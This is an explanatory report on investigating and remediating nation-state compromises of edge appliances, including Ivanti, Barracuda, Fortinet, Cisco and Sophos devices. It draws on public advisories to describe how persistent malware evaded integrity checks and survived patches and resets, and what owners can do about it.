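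It is harder when the flaw is in something staff need, such as the VPN login page. The maker may offer a workaround, usually a settings change that blocks the dangerous requests. Some security products also offer a "virtual patch", a filter in front of the device that recognises attempts to exploit the flaw and drops them. Fortinet released such filters for PHP2Shell. Zorz reports that it also advised owners of PHP servers to limit the size and complexity of incoming requests, but stressed that these limits were no substitute for patching. A filter stops only the attacks it was written to recognise, and it has to sit in front of the vulnerable device, which is awkward when that device is the outermost one on the network.

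Sometimes there is no workaround, as Cisco told customers about the products it was still checking for PHP2Shell. The owner can then switch off the vulnerable feature and keep the rest of the appliance running. For example, a company might turn off the SSL VPN on its firewall while the firewall keeps filtering traffic. Remote staff lose their usual way in, but the office stays online. If the company needs the feature, it can limit access to known addresses, though this is of little use for staff who travel.

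The last option is to disconnect the appliance, as the US government did in early 2024. UNC5221 had been exploiting two zero-days in Ivanti's VPN gateways since at least 3 December 2023, according to Lin, Wallace and colleagues (2024). Ivanti published a workaround in January while it prepared patches, but CISA then warned that some intruders had found ways around it. On 31 January Ivanti disclosed two more flaws, and the same day CISA ordered US civilian agencies to disconnect every Ivanti Connect Secure and Policy Secure device by the end of 2 February.

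The order was drastic because it gave agencies about two days to disconnect a system that many of their staff used to work from home. But attackers were exploiting the flaws widely, the devices had to be exposed to the internet to be useful, and the workaround was no longer effective. In those circumstances, losing remote access for a few days does less harm than leaving the devices connected.

CISA was more lenient in April 2025, when Ivanti had announced CVE-2025-22457 but patches for Policy Secure and ZTA Gateways were still more than two weeks away. It advised owners to "consider disconnecting" those devices. Ivanti knew of no attacks on either product, so the milder advice was reasonable for most organisations. A company that expects a state to target it specifically has more reason to disconnect early, because it might be attacked before it hears of attacks on anyone else.

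A company can disconnect a gateway at short notice only if its staff have another way to work. This could be a second VPN from a different maker, kept switched off until needed, or an access broker that already handles the most important applications. A second gateway of the same model would not help, because it has the same flaw. The company should also decide in advance who may order the disconnection, so that an engineer who reads the warning on a Friday night doesn't have to wait until Monday for approval.

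Disconnecting the gateway keeps out new intruders but does not help an organisation whose gateway is already compromised. UNC5221 had been exploiting the Ivanti flaws for two months by CISA's February 2024 deadline for disconnecting the gateways.

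## Checking whether an appliance has been compromised

An organisation that patches or disconnects a gateway after attacks have begun still has to find out whether an intruder got in first. Without EDR on the appliance, investigators have to rely on the limited data it keeps and on what other machines recorded about it.

### What an appliance keeps

The configuration is the easiest evidence to read. It lists the device's accounts, rules and settings, so an owner with an older copy can compare the two and spot a new administrator account within minutes. The local log records logins and errors, but appliances have little storage, so new entries soon overwrite old ones. When a program crashes, many appliances save a copy of the memory it was using, called a core dump. *Cutting Edge, Part 3* (Lin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), an account of Mandiant's work on attacks against Ivanti gateways,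 explains that a core dump can contain the malicious request and the address it came from.

The device's working memory holds the most evidence. It contains the running programs, the open connections and any malware that the intruder never saved to disk. All of this disappears when the power goes off.

Appliances usually keep no history of which programs ran or which files changed. They may not record requests from users who haven't logged in either, which is a serious gap when the flaw is in code that runs before login. Ivanti's gateway logs those requests only if the owner has turned that setting on. With the setting off, one attack that Lin and colleagues describe left only a single log entry, which recorded that a program had recently failed.

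Owners can't always read the evidence that exists. CISA's *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure and Policy Secure*, published with partner agencies in February 2024, warns that makers may encrypt these systems and restrict access to them. It advises investigators who can't get into the gateway to examine the machines around it.

### The order of work

An owner who suspects a break-in should isolate the appliance from the network but leave it switched on. Restarting it erases the memory, and installing a patch normally requires a restart. Investigators should copy the memory first and then the entire disk. With a virtual appliance, administrators can usually save both from the host machine in a few minutes. Copying them from a physical appliance may require the maker's help, which is another reason to run gateways in pairs, since staff can work through a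 clean replacement while the suspect device is isolated.

CISA lists reinstalling the software as the second response step and collecting evidence, such as running processes, as the fifth. CISA may not have intended a strict sequence, but an owner who follows the steps in order will erase the appliance's memory before anyone has examined it.

The next step is to compare the appliance's files with the manufacturer's originals. Doing this on another computer, using the copied disk, is safer because an intruder with full control of the appliance can change what it reports about itself.

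Investigators should then read the logs that the appliance sent to other machines. Intruders often delete local logs, but they can't easily reach copies on a separate server. Intruders can also stop the appliance from sending new entries, as they did in the 2025 attacks on Ivanti gateways, so a log server should raise an alarm when a gateway that normally sends thousands of lines an hour sends none. Mandiant's investigators also advise searching the unused parts of the disk for deleted local logs, and recovered fragments of deleted core dumps that way.

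Finally, investigators should look for logins and connections that start from the appliance itself. A gateway also forwards staff traffic, so they need to separate its own address from the ones it gives to laptops. The appliance itself should contact only a few machines, such as the company directory, the log server and the maker's update service. In the Ivanti cases, intruders scanned internal networks with tools already on the gateway and used its directory account to log in to Windows servers. Unit 42 also saw them take passwords from a gateway and connect to other systems by remote desktop.

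Attackers can give their servers domain names that look legitimate. Intruders who attacked Sophos firewalls in 2020 downloaded their malware from the domain "sophosfirewallupdate", and some who attacked Ivanti gateways sent stolen passwords to a domain that resembled the name of the security company Symantec. Investigators should therefore check destinations against the maker's published list.

This last check doesn't require the appliance to report accurately, or even to be available. A company that keeps records of its network traffic can start it immediately, while someone else copies the appliance's memory.

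### How Volexity found the first Ivanti campaign

Traffic from an appliance revealed the Ivanti campaign of 2023–2024. The American security company Volexity was monitoring a customer's network in early December 2023 when it noticed someone moving between servers. The intruder had planted web shells on several of them; these are small scripts on a web server that run whatever commands the intruder sends. SecurityWeek's *Volexity Catches Chinese Hackers Exploiting Ivanti VPN Zero-Days* reports that Volexity traced the activity to the customer's Ivanti Connect Secure gateway. Someone had wiped the gateway's logs and turned logging off, but older records of network traffic showed suspicious connections from it as early as 3 December.

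The traffic showed where the intruder had come from but not how they had got in. Volexity says, in an account reposted by Malware News, that it learned this from a copy of the gateway's memory, which contained traces of two previously unknown flaws that the intruder had exploited together. If the customer had restarted the gateway first, Ivanti might have taken much longer to learn what it needed to fix.

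Ivanti disclosed those two flaws on 10 January 2024 and three more over the following month. Another zero-day followed a year later.

| Disclosed | Flaw | What it let an intruder do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2024 | CVE-2023-46805 | Get past the login check |
| 10 January 2024 | CVE-2024-21887 | Run commands on the gateway |
| 31 January 2024 | CVE-2024-21893 | Reach restricted functions without logging in |
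| 31 January 2024 | CVE-2024-21888 | Gain an administrator's rights |
| 8 February 2024 | CVE-2024-22024 | Reach restricted functions without logging in, even on patched gateways |
| 8 January 2025 | CVE-2025-0282 | Run programs on the gateway without logging in |

The first intruders needed both of the flaws disclosed on 10 January, one to get past the login and the other to run commands. Ivanti's January workaround blocked that combination, but CVE-2024-21893 gave intruders another way to reach the second flaw. According to Lin and colleagues, a suspected Chinese cluster, UNC5325, was exploiting CVE-2024-21893 by 19 January, twelve days before Ivanti disclosed it.

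On 10 January Ivanti said intruders had attacked fewer than ten customers. Within a day, other organisations were reporting break-ins, and Volexity developed a way to detect one of the web shells from outside. On 14 January its scan found the web shell on more than 1,700 gateways. Help Net Security's *1,700 Ivanti VPN devices compromised. Are yours among them?* (2024) says Volexity scanned roughly 30,000 addresses, while a version of SecurityWeek's *Government, Military Targeted as Widespread Exploitation of Ivanti Zero-Days Begins* says about 50,000. So about 3% to 6% of those scanned had the web shell.

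The victims included governments and military departments, national telecoms companies, defence contractors, technology companies, banks, accountants and aviation firms, according to SC Media's *Attacks on Ivanti 0days scale to 1,700 VPNs*. The true number of victims was probably higher. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ivanti Zero-Days Exploited By Multiple Actors Globally* explains that the scan could not find the web shell on gateways whose owners had already applied the workaround or taken them offline. Intruders could still have got into those gateways before the owners acted.

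A web shell on a gateway doesn't mean that a spy went on to read the company's files. Mandiant found that much of the activity was automated and that intruders followed up on only a smaller group of victims. But CISA investigated several cases in which intruders had collected passwords stored on the gateways and moved into the internal network, and in some they had taken over the whole company directory.

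For at least 38 days before the announcement, UNC5221 attacked few organisations and tried to avoid notice. After the announcement, it broke into as many gateways as it could before their owners reacted, and other groups began attacking them too. An owner who applied the workaround on 12 January could therefore have been too late, even though attacks had been rare two days earlier.

### What UNC5221 installed in 2025

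UNC5221 attacked Ivanti gateways again in mid-December 2024 through CVE-2025-0282, the flaw targeted by the exploit on the leaked workstation. Ivanti said the attacks hit a "limited number" of customers, according to SecurityWeek's *Exploitation of New Ivanti VPN Zero-Day Linked to Chinese Cyberspies*. The malware was considerably harder to detect than the previous year's web shells.

*Ivanti Connect Secure VPN Targeted in New Zero-Day Exploitation* (Wolfram, Murchie and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical break-in. The exploit worked only against particular versions, so the intruders first sent requests that revealed which version a gateway was running. After getting in, they turned off one of the gateway's Linux protections, stopped it from sending logs to other machines and installed web shells. They then deleted selected log entries and turned the protection back on.

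The attackers removed only the lines about crashes, certificate errors, failed log forwarding and failures of Ivanti's own file checker. This is harder to spot than the empty log Volexity had found in 2023, because a log with a few lines missing looks normal. An owner would probably have to compare it with a copy kept elsewhere to notice the gaps.

The group could get back in through a hidden tunnel called SPAWNMOLE. It runs inside the gateway's web server and monitors incoming connections. It passes ordinary traffic on unchanged, so staff can log in as usual. When a connection begins with a particular sequence of bytes, SPAWNMOLE relays it to whichever machine the intruder specifies. The tunnel uses the web server's existing port, so an outside scan won't reveal a new one.

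The intruders also prepared for the owner to install a patch. One program, PHASEJAM, blocked the upgrade and showed the administrator a fake progress display with 13 steps. It then changed the version number, so the gateway appeared to be running the new software. Another program, SPAWNANT, let the real upgrade go ahead and copied itself into the new version. An owner therefore can't rely on the version number that a suspect gateway displays, or assume that a genuine upgrade has removed the malware.

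A program called DRYHOOK recorded the username and password of everyone who logged in successfully. The group also copied the gateway's database of sessions, keys and certificates. They disguised the copy as one of the website's style files and left it in a public folder, where it could be downloaded like any other part of the login page.

In spring 2025, attackers exploiting CVE-2025-22457 introduced a backdoor that exists only in memory, which Wolfram and colleagues named BRUSHFIRE. It attaches to the function that decrypts incoming traffic and reads each message. If a message starts with a certain string, BRUSHFIRE runs the code that follows. The installer deletes its temporary files as it finishes, which leaves very little evidence on the disk.

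A restart removes BRUSHFIRE, so the intruder has to break in again and can't use the same flaw if the owner has patched it. But restarting to install the patch also erases the best evidence of the intrusion, and the owner may never learn that the intruder left with working passwords. Wolfram and colleagues suggest watching for crashes of the gateway's web server and for unusual certificates from connecting computers, since both can show up before a restart.

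### Ivanti's integrity checker

Since 2021 Ivanti has offered owners of its gateways an Integrity Checker Tool. One version runs inside the gateway, and the owner downloads and runs the other separately. The gateway keeps a list of its files with a fingerprint of each, a number calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one character of a file changes its fingerprint, so the checker recalculates the fingerprints and reports files that someone has altered or added.

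Intruders evaded it in several ways:

- They replaced the fingerprint on the list with that of the altered file, so the two matched again. SPAWNANT also created a new digital signature for the changed list.
- They stored malware in folders that the checker skips, because files there change all the time in normal use. UNC5325 kept an encrypted web shell, BUSHWALK, in one of them.
- They cleaned up between scans. The internal checker runs every two hours by default. UNC5325 could activate BUSHWALK by visiting the gateway with a slightly misspelt browser name, use it and put the original file back before the next scan.
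- They kept malware such as BRUSHFIRE in memory, where a tool that compares files doesn't look.

Attackers who evaded a scan sometimes left a visible trace. Wolfram, Murchie and colleagues show a scan of a compromised gateway that stopped after only some of the usual steps. An administrator who looked only for a warning about altered files could easily have mistaken this for a clean result.

In its February 2024 advisory, CISA said that both versions of the checker had missed real break-ins. Its investigators had found web shells on gateways where the checker reported no mismatched files. CISA researchers also installed a virtual Ivanti gateway on a closed network, connected it to a test company directory and attacked it through the known flaws. They could read the passwords of staff who were logged in or had logged in earlier, and the directory administrator's password if someone had saved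 it during set-up.

They also kept full control of the gateway through upgrades and a factory reset, while the checker reported a clean installation. CISA advised owners to assume that a skilled intruder could do the same and then lie dormant. It urged them to consider this risk when deciding whether to keep using the gateways.

Ivanti disagreed, saying that nobody had seen the technique in a real attack and that an intruder who tried it remotely would lose the connection to the gateway before gaining a lasting foothold. It said customers were not at risk if they had patched and then reset a physical gateway, or installed a fresh copy of a virtual one. Two days before CISA's advisory, Ivanti had released a better version of the external checker, which let customers examine new and altered files without asking Ivanti to decrypt them. CISA also recommended using it.

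CISA has a much stronger case than Ivanti on whether owners could trust a clean result from the checker. It had web shells from real victims as evidence. Ivanti mainly replied that the checker takes a snapshot and "cannot necessarily detect" an intruder who has restored the original files, which largely concedes the point.

The evidence on whether malware can survive a factory reset is less clear. In early 2024, UNC5325 tried to make malware called LITTLELAMB.WOOLTEA survive one and failed. The malware tried the key for the software version then running, but the gateway's reset files were encrypted with the key for the version it had shipped with. Mandiant and Ivanti examined a gateway after such a reset and found no malware. This supports Ivanti's statement that no such attempt had succeeded, but this one failed because of a gap in the malware's code, which its developers could presumably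 fix. The failure also depended on the gateway having been updated at least once. Ivanti acknowledged that resets of virtual gateways, the kind CISA tested, had "not been consistently successful".

Ivanti says its integrity checker did alert a customer on the day of the attack in the case that led to the January 2025 disclosure. Wolfram, Murchie and colleagues confirm that the checker's alerts, together with other monitoring tools, led to the discovery, so UNC5221's efforts to hide from the checker did not always work.

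An alarm from the checker is strong evidence of a break-in, but a clean result is weaker evidence of safety, and how weak depends on the owner. Suppose that 5% of gateways are compromised and the checker catches half of them with no false alarms. A clean result then lowers an owner's chance of having an intruder from 5% to about 2.6%. If a state has targeted a defence firm, the chance of a break-in might be 30%, and the intruders might evade the checker nine times out of ten. After a clean result, the firm's chance of having an intruder is still about 28%. These percentages are illustrative, but the second case is more realistic for an important target because a group like UNC5221 can test its malware against the checker before using it.

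### What Sophos saw through its own firewalls

A manufacturer can sometimes detect break-ins that its customers can't. The British security company Sophos says it spent more than five years fighting China-based groups that attacked its firewalls. Its account, Pacific Rim, relies mainly on telemetry, the technical data that customers' firewalls send back to the company.

The first intrusion was at Sophos's own subsidiary in India, Cyberoam. In December 2018, Sophos analysts noticed that a computer used to run a video display on an office wall was scanning Cyberoam's network. The intruders had also got into Cyberoam's cloud systems and installed a rootkit, malware that hides deep in an operating system. Sophos now believes with high confidence that they were gathering information to help them write malware for network devices.

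In April 2020 intruders used a zero-day to attack large numbers of Sophos firewalls. Sophos quickly sent out a hotfix, a small patch that firewalls install automatically. The hotfix closed the flaw, removed the malware and made firewalls send Sophos more data, and more kinds of it, according to Sophos' *Pacific Rim timeline*. Sophos then searched its older data and found a firewall in Chengdu, China, that someone appeared to have used to test the attack.

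SecurityWeek reports that Sophos went further and, after taking legal advice, put its own monitoring software on firewalls that the attackers controlled. This let it watch them develop exploits, including one for a flaw it hadn't known about. IT-Online reports that Sophos prevented several attacks and obtained a copy of a bootkit (malware that loads before the operating system) before the attackers could use it widely. Sophos saw the bootkit only on one of the attackers' test devices.

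The attackers tried to stop Sophos's monitoring. In the April 2020 attack, their malware repeatedly switched off the setting that lets a firewall accept hotfixes. Later they blocked telemetry from the firewalls they compromised, and eventually from their own test devices, once they realised Sophos was collecting data there.

Sophos thinks the intruders' mass attacks in 2020 were failed attempts to build a network of hijacked firewalls for relaying later attacks. From mid-2022 the intruders worked by hand against selected organisations, mostly in the Indo-Pacific, including nuclear energy suppliers and regulators, military bodies, telecoms companies and state security agencies. In some cases they logged in to the firewall from inside the network with a valid administrator password. They had evidently got in another way and wanted the firewall as a hiding place, so investigators shouldn't assume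 that a compromised appliance was the entry point.

Sophos links different parts of this activity to three known Chinese groups, with varying confidence. It is highly confident that people in Sichuan province developed the exploits and that several state-sponsored groups then received them. It suspects, with moderate confidence, that a community of researchers around educational institutions in Chengdu reported flaws to makers while also passing them to people working for the state. In December 2024 the US government imposed sanctions on a Chengdu company, Sichuan Silence, and charged one of its employees over the April 2020 attack, which supports at least part of the account. Sophos sells security services and its account makes it look good, but it also published details that most makers would keep private, including an intrusion at its own subsidiary.

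### How far to trust a maker with access

Sophos's customers benefited from the company's access to their firewalls. Many received the April 2020 fix without doing anything. Sophos could also compare data from thousands of firewalls, which helped because an odd connection on one device is much more significant when it also appears on fifty others.

A maker that can send a hotfix to all its firewalls can also send them any other software. Sophos installed monitoring software on devices belonging to spies, and only law and company policy stop a maker from doing the same to an ordinary customer. An intruder who took over the maker's update system would have the same power. The theft from F5 shows that state intruders get into makers' networks.

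For most organisations, automatic hotfixes are still worth accepting. The danger of being slow to patch known flaws is well documented, while takeovers of a maker's update system are much rarer. An organisation with very sensitive work should first find out what data leaves the device, whether the maker can log in or only send signed updates, and whether each update leaves a record that the customer can read. It can also send a copy of the device's logs to its own server, so that it doesn't depend on the maker to notice an intruder.

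Owners should also ask the maker what it does when an appliance stops sending telemetry. The attackers' sabotage prevented Sophos from monitoring activity inside a firewall, but a sudden loss of telemetry is itself a clue. If the maker tells the customer within a day, the customer may be able to investigate before the local log is overwritten.

### Why 90 days of logs are not enough

Even a well-protected log server is no help once it has deleted the relevant entries. Mandiant reported a median of 122 days between break-in and discovery for espionage cases in 2025, so an organisation with the usual 90 days of logs would have had no record of the break-in itself in at least half of them. The table shows what different retention policies would preserve if deletion stopped on the day of discovery.

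| Logs kept for | Median espionage case, 122 days | Average BRICKSTORM case, 393 days |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | First 32 days missing | First 303 days missing |
| 180 days | Complete | First 213 days missing |
| 1 year | Complete | First 28 days missing |
| 18 months | Complete | Complete, with about 155 days to spare |

Logs from the first days of an intrusion matter most, because they show which flaw or password the intruder used and which machines they reached next. An organisation that keeps only 90 days of logs could see three months of a BRICKSTORM intruder's activity and still not know how they got in or whether the same route is still open.

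The real durations may be longer. Mandiant can measure only the intrusions that somebody discovered, so its figures leave out the best-hidden ones. If old logs no longer exist, the earliest surviving trace may also date from after the break-in, which makes the intrusion look shorter than it was.

Kutscher recommends keeping logs "well beyond" 90 days and sending them to central, long-term storage. The priorities are application and administrator logs from network devices, and records from the systems that run virtual machines. Based on Mandiant's figures, one year is a reasonable minimum for an edge appliance and 18 months is safer. A gateway that writes a gigabyte of logs a day would produce about 550 gigabytes in 18 months, which fits on one ordinary disk.

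The organisation should also stop all automatic deletion as soon as it suspects a break-in. Otherwise, a system that keeps logs for 90 days will delete another day of evidence each day the investigation lasts. If investigators take a month to reach the log server, the crucial week of logs may already be gone.

### What makers should record

Keeping logs for a long time only helps if the appliance records something useful. *Guidance on digital forensics and protective monitoring specifications*, published in February 2025 by Britain's NCSC and its partners, sets minimum requirements for logging and forensic copies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Eyes Launch Guidance to Improve Edge Device Security*. The Australian Signals Directorate's publication of the same title also directs the guidance at organisations that choose and deploy the devices, which can use it as a list of requirements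 when they buy.

The Ivanti campaigns suggest that such a standard could help preserve the record of a break-in. If gateways logged unauthenticated requests by default and sent each entry to another machine immediately, the record would usually leave the device before the intruder could delete it. Later entries would be less reliable, because an intruder with full control can block or alter them. A built-in tool would let ordinary owners copy a device's memory, as Volexity did. But the tool would run on a device the intruder might control, so a copy made from outside, as is possible with a virtual appliance, would still be better evidence.

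Makers have been slow to provide these features. In July 2026, more than a year after the guidance came out, a technical director at the NCSC again called on them to build in what the agency calls forensic observability. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Calls on Vendors to Embed ‘Forensic Observability’ in Network Devices* quotes him as saying that investigators still often have to rely on reverse engineering or specialist research into an appliance's flaws. In practice, they may have to break into a customer's firewall to check whether it has been compromised.

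## Choosing between patching, rebuilding and replacing a compromised appliance

An owner who finds an intruder on an appliance, or can't rule one out, has to decide whether to patch, rebuild or replace it. The choice depends mainly on where the intruder's code could be. A patch closes the flaw that let the intruder in but may leave that code in place. Rebuilding the appliance by reinstalling its software removes more of the code, and replacing the device removes still more but costs more.

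### Where an intruder's code can stay

An intruder can keep code in five parts of an appliance:

- Code in memory lasts only until the device restarts. The BRUSHFIRE backdoor on Ivanti gateways was of this kind.
- The writable disk holds logs, temporary files, scheduled tasks and the customer's own files. Patches mostly leave it alone, since customers don't want to lose those files with every update.
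- The saved configuration holds the owner's settings, often in a database. Owners copy it to backups, and from there to new devices.
- The system image is the maker's operating system and programs. A patch normally replaces it, but the software already on the device carries out the upgrade, so an intruder who controls that software can interfere. SPAWNANT got into new versions of Ivanti's software this way.
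- The boot code runs before the operating system. It includes the firmware on the device's chips and the boot loader, a small program that starts the operating system. Many upgrades don't touch it.

A factory reset rebuilds the device's system from a copy kept in its own storage. This removes an intruder only if they haven't altered that copy or the reset process. CISA's researchers kept control of a virtual Ivanti gateway through a reset. Reinstallation is safer because the owner formats the disk and installs a fresh copy from the manufacturer, but it may leave the boot code unchanged.

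### The Barracuda mail gateways

From at least 10 October 2022, intruders broke into Barracuda's Email Security Gateway by sending it emails with archives attached. A flaw in the code that unpacked the archives let the sender run commands on the gateway. *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability (CVE-2023-2868) Exploited Globally* (Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) tracks the group as UNC4841 and concludes with high confidence that it was spying for China.

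Many of the emails looked like clumsy spam, and some still contained placeholder text. Larsen and colleagues, who investigated the attacks for Barracuda, think this was deliberate, because an analyst is unlikely to look closely at a message that a spam filter has caught. The filter did not protect the gateway, which only had to receive the message for the attack to work, according to the FBI's *Suspected PRC Cyber Actors Continue to Globally Exploit Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability* (2023).

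On some gateways, the intruders then searched for messages to or from foreign ministries in Southeast Asia, and trade offices and well-known academics in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Almost a third of the victims that Larsen and colleagues identified were government agencies. SecurityWeek's *Chinese APT Was Prepared for Remediation Efforts in Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Attack* also lists technology, telecoms, aerospace, defence and semiconductor organisations among the victims.

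UNC4841 kept its code in several places on the disk. It added its main backdoor to the gateway's start-up script under the name BarracudaMailService, and scheduled tasks to reconnect to its servers every hour or every day. It inserted commands into Barracuda's own mail-handling programs. In at least one case it installed a rootkit that hid any running program whose name began with "Bar", so the backdoor would not have appeared in a list of running programs.

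| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 October 2022 | First known attack emails |
| 18 May 2023 | Barracuda hires Mandiant after reports of odd traffic from gateways |
| 19 May | Barracuda identifies the flaw |
| 20 May | Barracuda patches the flaw |
| 21 May | Barracuda starts sending out further patches to remove the intruders |
| 21–24 May | UNC4841 changes its malware and works intensively on victims in at least 16 countries |
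| 23 May | Barracuda announces the flaw |
| 31 May | Barracuda advises customers to replace compromised gateways |
| Early June | UNC4841's activity reaches its highest level of the whole campaign |
| 6 June | Barracuda repeats the advice, now more urgently |
| 23 August | The FBI tells owners to isolate and replace affected gateways |

Barracuda's clean-up failed because it showed the intruders what Barracuda had found. Within about two days they had changed at least nine components of their two main backdoors and moved the start-up command to a different script. Barracuda sent further patches, but according to Krebs on Security (2023), the company still saw malware running on some of the gateways. Barracuda then offered affected customers a free replacement, whatever patches they had installed.

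This step was so unusual that outside experts suspected an especially deep compromise. Krebs on Security quotes Caitlin Condon of Rapid7, who wrote that it implied malware that even wiping the device would not remove, and Nicholas Weaver, a researcher in Berkeley, who thought the intruders had probably corrupted the firmware. Later analyses by CISA and Mandiant don't support this. They describe files on the disk, altered programs and a tampered configuration, all of which a careful reinstallation could in principle remove. Replacement still made sense in June 2023 because Barracuda didn't yet know everything the intruders had installed, and they were changing it faster than Barracuda could write patches.

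### How a new Barracuda gateway could be reinfected

UNC4841 also prepared for victims to replace their gateways. One of its backdoors, which Mandiant calls DEPTHCHARGE and CISA calls SUBMARINE, could infect a new gateway when the owner restored a backup from the old one.

CISA found the malware inside the gateway's configuration database. The intruders had added a trigger, an instruction that the database runs automatically when the data changes in a certain way. The trigger unpacked the backdoor and started it with full control of the device. An owner who replaces a gateway normally exports its settings and loads them into the new one, and in this case the trigger was copied with them. Hive Pro's *Chinese Hacking Group Exploits Barracuda Zero Day* (2023) says the malware restored itself when the owner restored the backup, even on a new appliance.

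Mandiant described UNC4841 as deploying DEPTHCHARGE quickly after the replacement advice, but first saw it on 30 May, according to TechTarget's *Mandiant reveals new backdoors used in Barracuda ESG attacks*, a day before the date Larsen and colleagues give for the advice. The group may have guessed what Barracuda would do next. It was also reading mail at some affected customers, so it could have seen messages about the plan. Either way, an owner who suspects a mail gateway is compromised should discuss the response by phone.

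Mandiant infers that the group had built these tools in advance in case someone discovered the campaign. In SC Media's *Barracuda ESG hacks focused on China’s ‘high priority targets’*, Mandiant's researchers argue that the operation had enough money and planning to prepare for setbacks. The inference is reasonable because a new backdoor that fits one maker's database is hard to write and test in a week.

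Few victims received DEPTHCHARGE. Barracuda estimated that about 5% of active gateways were compromised. Mandiant found DEPTHCHARGE on 2.64% of the compromised gateways, and SKIPJACK, a backdoor hidden in one of Barracuda's own mail programs, on 5.8%. Rapid7 counted roughly 11,000 vulnerable gateways on the internet in June 2023. If that was close to the total number in use, about 550 were compromised, some 32 had SKIPJACK and about 15 had DEPTHCHARGE. Most victims who restored an old configuration therefore probably did so safely. But the intruders chose government bodies and technology companies for DEPTHCHARGE, so victims of that kind could not assume that restoring one was safe.

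### Whether Barracuda's patch worked

The FBI called Barracuda's patches "ineffective" in August 2023 and said it was still seeing active intrusions. Barracuda's security chief, Riaz Lakhani, told Cybersecurity Dive that the patch had fully fixed the flaw and that the company recommended replacement out of caution. Mandiant also found no gateways newly compromised through the flaw after 20 May.

The two sides were mostly talking about different things. The patch seems to have kept new intruders out, but those already inside stayed. The FBI also described affected gateways as still "vulnerable to this exploit", but published no evidence for that. Mandiant had Barracuda's data from every gateway in use, so its account of the flaw is probably better. But the FBI was right about what mattered to owners of compromised gateways, because a patched device with a backdoor is no safer than an unpatched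 one.

Barracuda and the FBI also disagreed about who should replace a gateway. Barracuda said that customers who saw no warning on their gateway's screen had no reason to think it was compromised. In one passage, the FBI told customers to remove all of these gateways, though elsewhere it referred only to affected ones. It said the intruders had often hidden their traces, so examining the gateway alone might not reveal a compromise. If about one gateway in 20 was compromised, the FBI's broader advice meant replacing 19 clean devices for each infected one. That is a lot to ask of a small business that foreign states are unlikely to target, but it is sensible for a foreign ministry or a defence company.

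### COATHANGER on Fortinet firewalls

Dutch intelligence found more persistent malware on a Fortinet firewall at the Dutch defence ministry. The intruders had broken in during 2023 through CVE-2022-42475, a flaw in the SSL VPN, and installed a backdoor that the Dutch named COATHANGER. ITPro's *Thousands of Fortinet's FortiGate edge devices were exposed* quotes their explanation that the malware puts a backup of itself into the process that restarts the device, so each restart reinstalls it. It also survives firmware upgrades.

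According to Help Net Security's *20,000 FortiGate appliances compromised by Chinese hackers*, the Dutch agencies knew only one way to remove the COATHANGER malware, which was to format the device, reinstall the software and configure it again. Since this works, the malware evidently stays on the disk and not in the boot code, and the owner doesn't need new hardware.

The agencies published this in February 2024, and by June they had learned that the campaign was much larger. The Dutch NCSC's *Ongoing state-sponsored cyber espionage campaign via vulnerable edge devices* reports that the same Chinese state group got into at least 20,000 Fortinet firewalls in 2022 and 2023. The victims included dozens of Western governments and many companies in the defence industry. The group knew about the flaw for at least two months before Fortinet disclosed it and compromised 14,000 of the devices in that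 time, so patching immediately after disclosure could have protected at most the other 30%.

The figure of 20,000 counts every firewall the group entered, including those where it never installed COATHANGER. The group came back later to install malware only where a victim interested it. The Dutch agencies don't know how often it did so, but think it could probably have extended its access to hundreds of victims. Because the malware came later, a firewall compromised in November 2022 may have had nothing suspicious on it when its owner installed the patch in December, and the owner could reasonably have taken it for clean. The group might still have been able to return, depending on what it had left behind or copied.

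### The file links on patched Fortinet firewalls

In April 2025, Fortinet disclosed that an intruder had kept access to patched firewalls without leaving any program on them. The intruder had first broken in through CVE-2022-42475 or one of two later SSL VPN flaws. *Multiple FortiGate devices compromised with a persistent read-only access* (Mankowski, 2025), from Austria's national computer emergency team, explains that the intruder then created a symbolic link, an entry in one folder that leads to another part of the disk. The intruder placed the link in the folder that holds translations of the VPN login page. Anyone can read that folder without logging in, so anyone who knew about the link could read the firewall's files, including its full configuration.

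Fortinet's patches for the three flaws left the link in place because it was among the user's files and not the system's, which is also why detection tools missed it (Irish NCSC, 2025). Even if an owner had installed every patch on time after a break-in, the intruder could still have copied the current configuration at any time. Only firewalls that had used the SSL VPN were at risk.

The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit group that scans the internet for compromised devices, found several thousand affected firewalls worldwide, including up to 840 in Austria. Austria's computer emergency team had learned of the problem from a third party at the start of 2025 and began warning Austrian operators in February, about two months before Fortinet told the public. Neither the Austrian nor the Irish warning names a state as the attacker.

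Fortinet eventually removed the link with software versions 7.6.2, 7.4.7, 7.2.11, 7.0.17 and 6.4.16. A patch can therefore remove what an intruder left behind, but only if the maker has already found it and written a clean-up for it. The owner still has to change any passwords and keys in the configuration, because an update does not delete the intruder's copy.

### ArcaneDoor and the Cisco firewalls

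In the ArcaneDoor campaign, intruders whom Cisco links to an unnamed state hid several kinds of malware in different parts of Cisco firewalls. A step that removed one kind could therefore leave another in place.

The UK NCSC described the first set of tools in April 2024. *Line Dancer* (2024) covers a program that ran only in memory and loaded whatever further code the intruders sent. The agency asked owners who found it to contact Cisco before restarting the firewall. *Line Runner* (2024) covers a companion web shell that survived restarts. If both were installed, restarting the firewall erased the evidence of Line Dancer but left the intruders a way back in.

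By September 2025 the same intruders had changed the boot loader. Their bootkit, RayInitiator, starts before the firewall's operating system and loads a second program, LINE VIPER, into memory. Security Affairs' *UK NCSC warns that attackers exploited Cisco firewall zero-days* reports that RayInitiator survives restarts and firmware upgrades. A restart clears LINE VIPER from memory, but the intruders can use RayInitiator to load it again.

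The bootkit worked on Cisco's ASA 5500-X firewalls that lacked secure boot. According to the UK NCSC's *RayInitiator & LINE VIPER*, all the models the intruders attacked had already reached the end of support or were due to reach it on 30 September 2025. Replacement was an easy decision because the owners would have had to buy new firewalls soon anyway.

On 23 April 2026, CISA updated its emergency directive on Cisco firewalls after finding another backdoor, FIRESTARTER, on newer models. Paganini (2026), in *CISA reports persistent FIRESTARTER backdoor on Cisco ASA device in federal network*, reports that intruders installed it on a federal agency's Firepower firewall in September 2025 and that it remained after the agency applied the patches. According to SecurityWeek, they installed it before 25 September, when CISA first ordered agencies to patch. An agency that followed the order exactly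 could therefore have had an intruder for another seven months.

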